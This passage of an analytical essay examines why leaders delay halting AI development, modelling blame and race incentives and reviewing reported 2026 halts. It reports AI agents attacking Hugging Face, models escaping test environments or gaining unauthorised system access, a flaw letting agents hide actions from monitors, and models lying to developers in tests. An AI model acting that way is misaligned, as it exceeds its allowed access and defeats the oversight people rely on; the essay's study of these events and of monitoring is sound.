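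The reasoning against a general evacuation was sound. If 73 deaths among 3 million evacuees is a fair guide, moving all 6.5 million people in the metropolitan area would have killed about 160. Planners can map in advance the strip of coast that a surge threatens, but nobody could be sure which neighbourhoods the rain would flood, so most of those people would have left homes that stayed dry. A member of the state commission on the Rita evacuation, who had little reason to favour Turner after narrowly losing the 2015 mayoral election to him, wrote in The Independent that trying to evacuate Houston would almost certainly have killed more people.

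The best criticism of the decision came from The Federalist, which objected that nobody had proposed moving everyone, and that officials could have evacuated the elderly, the sick and some flood-prone areas. Texas had rewritten its plans after Rita, and there was far less trouble when officials ordered a quarter of a million people out before Hurricane Ike in 2008. At Rita's death rate, about six people would die in an evacuation of that size. But frail people are harder to move safely, and the 23 who died in the bus fire were nursing home patients. Houston's officials learned a true lesson from Rita about moving 3 million people at once, but they may have applied it too widely.

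### Mueller and the warnings that failed

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the record of failed warnings should make people doubt current warnings about AI. In a September post, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) lists earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister and others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it. Worries about Japan, China and terrorism followed, and Mueller suggests that AI was what remained for alarmists to worry about.

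He also complains that today's warnings are hard to refute. If people warn that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, and humanity survives, they can claim to have been 90 percent right. He is correct that a quiet decade would prove little. Someone who began by thinking the risk was equally likely to be 10 percent or zero would still put a 47 percent probability on the 10 percent figure afterwards. But the same is true of any modest probability, including the ones insurers use, and it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

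Past false alarms are better evidence about the people who issue warnings than about a particular danger. If one kind of warning has nearly always been false, a stranger's warning of that kind deserves little trust until someone examines the reasons for it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) draws a similar lesson from failed predictions of technological doom, but grants that each case must be judged on its own reasoning.

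One reply to Mueller is that people reduced some of these dangers because they had been warned. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, and the nuclear powers later set up hotlines and signed treaties limiting their arsenals. Mueller quotes with approval a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but somebody usually has to raise the alarm before society decides. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of another New York Times essay, notes that warnings meant to prevent a disaster end up looking like prophecies, which people then judge by whether the disaster came.

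The reply that precautions worked also needs evidence in each case. Fear of retaliation may have done more than the 1925 ban to keep gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. The Cold War might have stayed cold without any of the treaties, and nobody can compare it with a Cold War that lacked them. Mueller's list therefore mixes dangers that were never serious with others that people may have contained. His strongest example is Morgenthau's prediction, which left no room for precautions to work and so was wrong whether or not they did.

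## How the two effects combine in a decision to halt AI

A person who has to act on a sound warning about AI may have reasons to wait that are unrelated to the danger. Together, omission bias and the preparedness paradox could strengthen those reasons much more than either would alone. The argument has four premises, each only partly true: halting is more conspicuous than continuing at an AI company, nobody learns afterwards whether a halt was needed, some disasters would leave nobody to assign blame, and a company that halts alone falls behind its rivals. The figures below are invented because nobody has measured how much blame or credit an AI executive can expect.

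### Halting is the act people notice

A training run continues until someone stops it, and rivals' progress makes continuing look normal. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the lull in AI development in August 2026 to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down behind a safety car and can't overtake. Siegler admits that the comparison is imperfect, because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Without one, a company that slows down may lose the place that a driver would keep under a yellow flag, and it also has to explain its decision.

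If people see continuing as an omission, omission bias lowers *b*, the blame for a disaster after a decision not to halt.

The default is less clear than this suggests, though. Pre-training, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, begins only when somebody approves it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Technically this was an omission, but the company's staff and investors presumably expected the run to begin, so the delay was the departure from the norm. If people see building the model as an act too, omission bias could reduce the blame for an AI disaster by much less than the half assumed below, or not at all.

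### Nobody learns whether the halt was needed

The personal threshold a / (a + b + r) assumes that people eventually find out whether a halt was needed. If they never do, and treat every halt as needless, the leader pays *a*, the blame for a needless halt, every time and never earns the credit *r*. Continuing still costs p × b on average. Halting therefore suits the leader when p × b > a, or

p > a / b

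With a = 20, b = 100 and r = 30, the threshold rises from 13.3 to 20 percent. If omission bias then halves b to 50, the threshold rises to 40 percent.

Outsiders may sometimes recognise that a halt was needed, because they can learn something about the danger. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. Such a vulnerability doesn't show that a disaster was coming, though. If outsiders recognise a needed halt in a fraction q of cases, the threshold becomes a / (b + q × (a + r)). With q at one half and b back at 100, the threshold is 16 percent.

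The threshold also depends on what people assume when they can't tell whether a halt was needed. If they give an unexplained halt half the blame of a needless one, *a* falls to 10 and the threshold to 10 percent, lower than if they had known the truth. The preparedness paradox delays halts only when people assume that an unexplained halt was needless. AI companies face some of this suspicion. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow down, EconoTimes asked in the headline of *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether this was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat".

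### Disasters that leave nobody to blame

People can be blamed for a disaster only if someone survives to blame them. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He adds in a commentary for LawAI that no court could enforce an ordinary award of damages after such a catastrophe. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he proposes making developers pay for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

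Suppose half of the possible disasters would leave nobody to assign blame. The average blame then falls from 50 to 25, and the threshold doubles again to 80 percent. If more than 60 percent of the possible disasters left nobody to assign blame, the threshold would pass 100 percent, and halting would be worse for the leader's standing even if disaster were certain. In the same invented example, a halt that always works does more good than harm for everyone affected, taken together, once the chance of disaster passes 1 percent.

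The table shows how lost blame and the preparedness paradox reinforce each other:

| Average blame for a disaster | Threshold if people recognise a needed halt | Threshold if they never do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 percent | 20 percent |
| 50, if omission bias halves it | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| 25, if half of disasters also leave nobody to blame | 26.7 percent | 80 percent |

Losing the credit for prevention raises the threshold for halting by less than 7 points when a leader expects heavy blame for a disaster. It raises the threshold by more than 53 points when the leader expects little of that blame, because the credit was most of the remaining incentive to halt.

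A disaster could bankrupt an AI company well before it was severe enough to cause human extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether AI companies are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to compensate their victims fully. It uses damages of about $20 billion as a practical test, since insurers could feasibly cover most of that. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, so it could probably pay that much now. Damages of several trillion dollars would bankrupt it, and beyond that point a worse disaster would cost its shareholders nothing more. If the public survived, it could still disgrace or imprison the people responsible.

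An executive who expects to die in the disaster has a strong reason to prevent it, regardless of who survives to assign blame. Suppose that this fear adds 200 to the average loss from a disaster. The 80 percent threshold then falls to 20 / 225, or 8.9 percent. But the fear favours a halt only to the extent that halting makes the executive less likely to die. If rivals would probably cause the same disaster anyway, so that halting alone would prevent it only one time in ten, only 20 of the 200 counts and the threshold is 20 / 45, or 44 percent.

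### A company that halts alone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of a race around the possibility that a rival will go ahead anyway. Two rivals can each deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Deploying costs I and wins a prize V. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected results are:

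- deploying first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the comparison. Deploying first is better than waiting whenever π × V > I, however large D is. For example, if π is 0.5, V is 500, D is 1,000 and I is 10, the expected result is −260 for deploying first and −500 for waiting. Each side would therefore deploy, although both would do better, with a result of zero, if neither did. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

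Tan assumes that the rival will deploy whatever happens. In this example, waiting would be better if there were more than a 48 percent chance that the rival would also hold back. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the two sides choose before the race is under way and the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. He also assumes that the winner takes everything, though several AI companies currently sell competing models. If rivals shared the prize equally, the pressure to go first would disappear from his formula.

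Real companies do seem to find it a disadvantage to halt alone. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause, which recovers part of the lost time. More generally, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh says in a speech (Australian Treasury, 2026) that competition rewards capability more than safety, which is one reason why institutions invest too little in preventing extinction.

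In the personal threshold, losing ground to rivals adds a loss k to every halt. With k = 10, the threshold for a leader whose average blame for a disaster is 25 becomes 30 / 25, or 120 percent. By this threshold, the leader would not halt even if disaster were certain.

Rivals could avoid this loss by stopping together, but an agreement to slow down may break the law against cartels. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

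ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slower America would lose less of its lead than people expect. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not erase it. This argument is strong for a government that can slow all of its companies at once, but weak for a single company whose closest rivals are American and would keep publishing models for Chinese companies to learn from.

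### When blame or patience points the other way

A visible early incident can reverse the incentives, as it did for the regulators who paused a vaccine after six cases of clotting. A company may also gain from looking careful. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. UA.News also reports that a broker recommended the shares that day and that the company joined a major stock index, so the rise is poor evidence that investors admired its caution, though it is some evidence that they were not horrified. The journalist Reed Albergotti has suggested that slowing down suits the companies anyway, because each new model costs more and investors could see a clearer path to profit without an endless race. If he is right, fear of blame gives those executives little reason to put off a halt, and a halt is weaker evidence of danger.

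Some delay is good judgment. In the example in which a halt causes a loss of 10, always works, and would prevent a loss of 1,000, the danger might have a 2 percent chance of being real. The company could halt now, or it could continue for a month, after which a test will show for certain whether the danger is real. If a real danger had a one-in-ten chance of striking during that month, waiting would have an expected loss of 2, plus about 0.2 for the halts that follow a bad result, which is far less than the loss of 10 from halting now. If the chance were one in two, the expected loss from waiting would be about 10.1, slightly more than from halting now.

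Waiting is therefore worthwhile when useful information will arrive before most of the danger does, or when people can repair the harm. Neither condition holds for an unrecoverable disaster that comes without warning. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason than uncertainty for early precaution against rare catastrophes. But he also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

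Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, agrees about the side effects and distrusts broad halts. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory, he argues for restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". He suggests that a ban on training new models that still allowed sales could make companies compete harder for customers before the ban ended. A limit on capability could start a race to get as close to the limit as possible. Halts can also protect the leading companies from those trying to catch up, and inspectors may struggle to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use.

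He thinks a pause that outsiders can verify should be among the options, and that the best reason for one is to let safety research catch up.

Limits tied to measurable risks help a leader who fears blame, because outsiders can check the measurement that justifies a halt. But these limits only work if someone can measure the danger while there is still time to act. Barak expects this to be possible. He says current models mostly fail in ways related to the task, such as cheating on it, and don't secretly pursue some other goal. If such scheming emerged, he thinks careful monitoring throughout training would probably show signs of it.

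### Would an early incident prompt a halt?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect little help from warning signs. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an end to the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They point out that models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that this had drawn little reaction. They expect each slightly worse attempt to seem like old news by the time it happens.

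They also doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a real disaster. An AI weak enough to be stopped after doing harm is by definition not the kind they fear most. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon, companies could say that the model had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was a more intelligent one. They cite COVID-19 as a wasted warning, because the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. COVID-19 is a weak test, though, because the virus's origin is still in dispute, and a warning from AI might be easier to trace.

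Tan reaches a similar conclusion from his model. An accident might persuade both rivals that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a catastrophe does not affect who deploys first. If each rival also believes its own system is safer than the other's, the prospect of a more severe catastrophe makes both hurry, since each would rather run the risk itself than leave it to the other. Tan allows that a severe accident could help by pushing governments to change the rewards, through liability or sharing the prize.

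But an accident may also persuade rivals that their systems are less likely to be safe, which makes them more cautious in Tan's formula. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example above, the smallest prize worth racing for rises from 20 to 40. That is still far below the threshold of 6,040 that Tan would recommend for the two rivals together.

The events of 2026 fit neither extreme. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI halted some of its training. That was a substantial response, but the repairs that The Tribune lists for the September halt were software patches, tighter network limits and better monitoring. These make it harder for a model to get out, but they don't explain why it tried. So far, companies have been readier to fix what went wrong in an incident than to reconsider whether to build the next model.

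### Four predictions

If expected blame drives decisions to halt AI, it should leave a pattern that observers can check.

The two effects together make halts likely to follow visible harm and unlikely to come before it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI slowed its training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. Anthropic's delay counts against this pattern because Amodei said that no incident had caused it, though it came after months of alarming news about both companies' agents. An incident is also evidence of danger, so even an executive with no fear of blame would halt after one. A better test would compare incidents that became public with equally serious ones that stayed inside the company. If only the public ones led to halts, fear of blame would be the more likely explanation.

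We should also expect halts to be short, because a company can show concern with a brief one without giving up much. OpenAI halted for 11 days in September, and Anthropic planned to halt for at least six weeks. But a halt can also be short because the repairs were quick, so how it ends matters more than how long it lasts. UA.News reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic keeps that promise only if it says in advance what would satisfy it.

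Together, the two effects should lead leaders to call for a joint halt before they halt alone, since a joint halt spreads the blame and doesn't put them behind competitors. Amodei did this in September, two months before Anthropic's own delay. OpenAI instead halted alone in August. A disinterested leader would also call for a joint halt if halting alone would achieve very little. Stronger evidence of the two effects would be a leader who publicly estimated a danger high enough to justify halting alone, and then waited for others to halt.

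If a quiet period follows a halt, people will probably take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Some loss of concern would be reasonable, especially among people who doubted that the halt would work. To test whether people lose too much concern, pollsters could ask them before a halt how likely the danger is to be real and how likely the halt is to stop it, then repeat the first question a year later. People whose estimates fell much further than their earlier answers justified would be showing the preparedness paradox. But hardly anyone changed sides after the Year 2000 repairs, so the polls might instead find that sceptics and worriers both think the quiet proved them right.

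## What AI developers and governments did when a halt was at issue

In 2019, seven years before the halts of 2026, critics accused AI developers of exaggerating the danger of a program that could write a plausible paragraph. Some people still bring up that argument.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a text from its opening lines. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it was worried about "malicious applications" such as fake news, spam and impersonation. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong.

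Much of the press reduced this to a claim that the program was too dangerous to release. Many researchers laughed, and some joked on Twitter that they too had trained something trivial and were afraid to share it. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype, of spreading fear and of making its work impossible for others to check. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full version in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

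That outcome could mean that the danger never existed or that the delay gave people time to prepare. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full GPT-2 at about the same size, which they built with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Nobody has shown that it led to a wave of fake news, so the full GPT-2 was probably safe to publish by August. Their release is weaker evidence about February, because by August people had spent six months studying the smaller versions.

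Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had announced a copy of GPT-2 in June and then decided not to release it. He argued that researchers should get used to restraint before someone built a model that really needed it. On that view, even a needless halt is useful practice. The argument is decent if false alarms don't damage trust much, but withholding GPT-2 drew a fair amount of ridicule.

### A pledge withdrawn and a model held back

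In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its more capable models need, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This in effect builds *k*, the loss a company suffers when it halts and its rivals don't, into company policy. The reasoning is defensible, since a halt that rivals ignore may prevent very little. But the pledge no longer applies when the race is closest, which is also when developers have the least time to check their work. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

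*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in techtrenches.dev, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic, reports what Amodei wrote on X in October. He said Anthropic had held back Mythos, its most powerful model, from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No public accident had forced the delay. The newsletter calls his statement a defensive post written months after the fact. If so, the longest halt of the year earned Anthropic very little credit, because hardly anyone heard what the company had given up until the halt was over.

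### The order to restrict Fable 5

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company a private letter imposing an export control. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company needed permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

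In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted that day, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic publicly attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, in a statement reproduced by MLex (2026).

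Anthropic objected that a demonstration it had looked at showed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any trick. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

The availability of other models affects how well a halt would work more than how dangerous Fable 5 is. If an attacker could switch to an equally capable model nine times out of ten, disabling Fable 5 would prevent at most a tenth of the harm, and the threshold for halting it would be at least ten times as high as for a halt that always works. This is the best argument against the order, but it depends on Anthropic's interpretation of a demonstration that the public hasn't seen.

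The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. NDTV Profit noted in *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) that neither side explained what had changed technically. An outsider can't tell whether the halt led to a fix for a serious weakness, led to a fix for a trivial one, or ended because the two sides had reached a deal.

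Officials may have acted so quickly, with no known attack, because they had a warning on file. An official who received the Amazon report and left the model running would have had to explain that decision after an attack, while the losses from switching it off fell on Anthropic and its customers. In the personal threshold, *b* was large and *a* was small. But officials may simply have believed the report. Relations were also already bad because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk. Nothing published shows which of these mattered.

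NDTV Profit reported that critics immediately argued the shutdown gave Chinese developers of freely available models time to catch up. The order also affected OpenAI, which limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration approved. OpenAI warned that this kind of oversight shouldn't become the long-term default.

### OpenAI's summer halts

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It first stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume.

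OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it attempts, is one of the main ways developers make models more capable. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to a later company post. The August post describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so the public heard about it when it was over or nearly over.

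Besides the attack, OpenAI cited its conclusion on 7 August that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Worry about headlines over the attack could explain the August halt, and so could the Astra measurements. Since both came within a few weeks, it's unclear from the halt which mattered more. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the post, and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

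OpenAI admitted that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes about 20 percent of the computing power spent on running the monitored models. Before July, the company monitored the work it thought riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

The most interesting change, though small, made stopping the default when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary. The system alerts three teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

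Pausing a task over an unexplained alarm makes sense because the halt threshold, the probability of a breach above which a pause is worthwhile, is very low. If, with invented numbers, pausing one task loses 1 unit of value, a serious breach would lose 10,000, and a pause prevents the breach half the time, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.02 percent. Almost any alarm that people can't explain would then justify a pause. Halting an entire training run loses far more, which raises the threshold, and OpenAI didn't adopt the same rule there.

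On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures got much less attention than OpenAI's pause.

### What the September halt turned up

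OpenAI's second halt began on 20 September, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. Eight days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope it was given. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November.

OpenAI announced the halt within days of its start. It resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so for 22 days people outside the company could reasonably have believed that the halt was still on. Companies have a reason to announce a halt more quickly than its end, since halting looks responsible and resuming leads people to ask whether anything has changed.

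During the halt, OpenAI tested whether AI agents could escape. In its account, quoted by The Tribune, the agents found flaws in outside software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and some escaped. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. So the tests also gave some evidence that existing protections worked.

This gives outsiders more to go on than a quiet outcome. Suppose that before the halt someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's containment was seriously weak. Suppose also that tests like these would find escapes 90 percent of the time if it was weak, and 30 percent of the time if it was basically sound, since any large system has some bugs. After the tests the probability that containment was weak is

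0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48

or about 56 percent. When the only news was that nothing had happened, the same starting figure of 30 percent barely moved, or fell.

OpenAI both halted and reported the findings, and it benefits if the halt looks necessary. If it would have announced flaws whatever it found, outsiders learn nothing from the announcement. But outsiders can check one finding. During the tests OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by much web software, and Brotli's maintainers issued corrected versions and a public record of the problem, as Reuters reported. The error had been corrected in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but no new version had come out. The halt therefore protected people who had no connection to OpenAI.

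The rest of the evidence is less independent than it looks. METR and Redwood Research, which had evaluated OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, were told that the company had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses. They said they hadn't verified the repairs.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's decision to put off pre-training its next model, announced on 30 November, looks like the best evidence that a company can halt before anything goes wrong, since by Amodei's account there was no credible suspicion of an incident. The company used the time for safety and security work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted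 computing clusters, which make its models harder to steal.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers had examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. Faster progress also means the dangers grow faster, so safety staff get less time for each advance.

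The hostile newsletter found several weak points. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had also already disclosed, in the investor risk section of its 26 October share prospectus, that it was putting off pre-training by more than a month.

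A false statement in Anthropic's prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay it describes was almost certainly real, as the newsletter concedes. But investors could have read about the delay five weeks before the shares rose by 15.9 percent in a day, so the price should already have reflected it. The rise is therefore even weaker evidence of how investors feel about halts than its coincidence with a stock index change suggested.

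A company can earn credit from job candidates as well as from voters and investors. Amodei wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this strategy a race to the top. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates mention the practice to fit in, which would exaggerate its importance. The essay's deeper objection is that Anthropic, by its chief executive's own admission, is also racing to build superintelligence, and draws others into both races.

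If recruits do reward caution, *r* is higher for an AI company than it was for the mayors and legislators who spent money on flood defences. But recruits can only reward caution they know about, and few would have heard about a model that a company held back without announcing it.

### Who blamed whom

Officials have directed their formal inquiries at incidents. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack can't have been its only cause. Neither inquiry set out to examine whether a company had halted too readily.

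People who blamed companies for halting, or for calling for halts, mostly questioned their motives. The investor Michael Burry, among others, has called the appeals to slow down self-serving. The newsletter's author wrote of hearing the same message since 2019, the year of GPT-2, and read the November essay as a request for regulation from a newly listed company with shares to sell. The charge has some merit, because rules that slow everyone down can protect whoever is ahead. But a company can also profit from a true warning, so the charge doesn't show that the danger is small.

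President Trump objected on other grounds, promising in September never to "stifle" AI as industry leaders were urging caution, the Associated Press reported. Yet three months earlier his administration had ordered the Fable 5 restrictions, which Ghaffary and Eastland called the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to that time. The two positions are compatible, because restricting one company's model for foreigners is a security measure that burdens that company, while slowing the whole industry would harm far more people and might help China. But they show that a leader's general attitude to halts predicts little about how he will decide a particular one.

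Anthropic also drew criticism from the opposite side. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies. Some of them think a six-week delay is far too little. So in late November some critics saw the halt as a sales pitch and others saw it as a token gesture, and neither group was likely to give the company credit for it.

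### Asking for limits on everybody

Calls for joint limits began before most of the halts. In July, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In an essay in September, he wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on growing its models at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

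Amodei's September essay was more of a change of mind. Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had come too early, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks and so studying them would have revealed little about more dangerous ones. He had since been persuaded by AI beginning to help build its own successors, and by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had given them. He also conceded that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

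In November he wanted legislation that would let regulators block the release of a model, and even its training or use inside a company, if the risks were unacceptable. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would convince him of that.

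Under the November proposals, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. According to the newsletter, it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The gap may roughly measure how much competition reduces a company's willingness to wait, since fear of losing ground easily explains it. A purely public-spirited calculation would also explain it, because a joint wait should prevent more harm per day than a wait by one company. Amodei also describes the 14 days as an experiment.

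Some employees want to go much further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones entirely. Altman had praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

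The anonymous sources aren't a representative sample of employees, because someone who thinks the models are under control has little reason to call a reporter. The article also doesn't give a number for "many" employees. But these people see results that outsiders don't, and anonymity frees them from the blame that a chief executive would face for halting. They would also bear little of the commercial loss, apart from any fall in the value of their shares. That may make them better judges of the danger than of what everyone else would lose from a halt.

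Their debate also shows that the word "halt" covers measures with very different effects. One option was to stop releasing the best models and use them only inside the companies. That would keep them away from criminals and may work very well against misuse by customers, but it does almost nothing against a model that breaks out of its own laboratory. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

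### The predictions against the record

If blame and the preparedness paradox together push AI companies toward delay, we would expect halts to follow visible harm and to be short. We would also expect leaders to call for joint action before they halt alone, and people to say after a quiet period that the danger was exaggerated.

| Halt in 2026 | What it interrupted | What came before it | How long it lasted |
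|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | A release | No public incident | February to June |
| Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A service in use | A report of weak safeguards | 18 days |
| OpenAI slows training | Training and internal use | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Training | Three break-ins by its models | Several weeks |
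| OpenAI stops training again | Training and internal use | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A release | Worrying internal tests | Planned October release dropped |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | A run not yet begun | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks |

Only three of the seven halts came after an AI had broken into or out of a system, but those were also the only cases in which a company stopped its own work while it was running. This pattern fits the prediction about visible harm better than the count alone suggests. When companies acted without a prior incident, they held back something that hadn't started or gone on sale. Only the government shut down a working service before any known harm, and it did not own that service.

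That is close to what we would expect from the default. A company can delay a release or a training run by leaving the decision for later, but once the work is running, someone has to order it to stop and explain why. However, the table has only seven cases, and it includes only halts that became public, so it would miss a company that quietly stopped a running project after a bad test.

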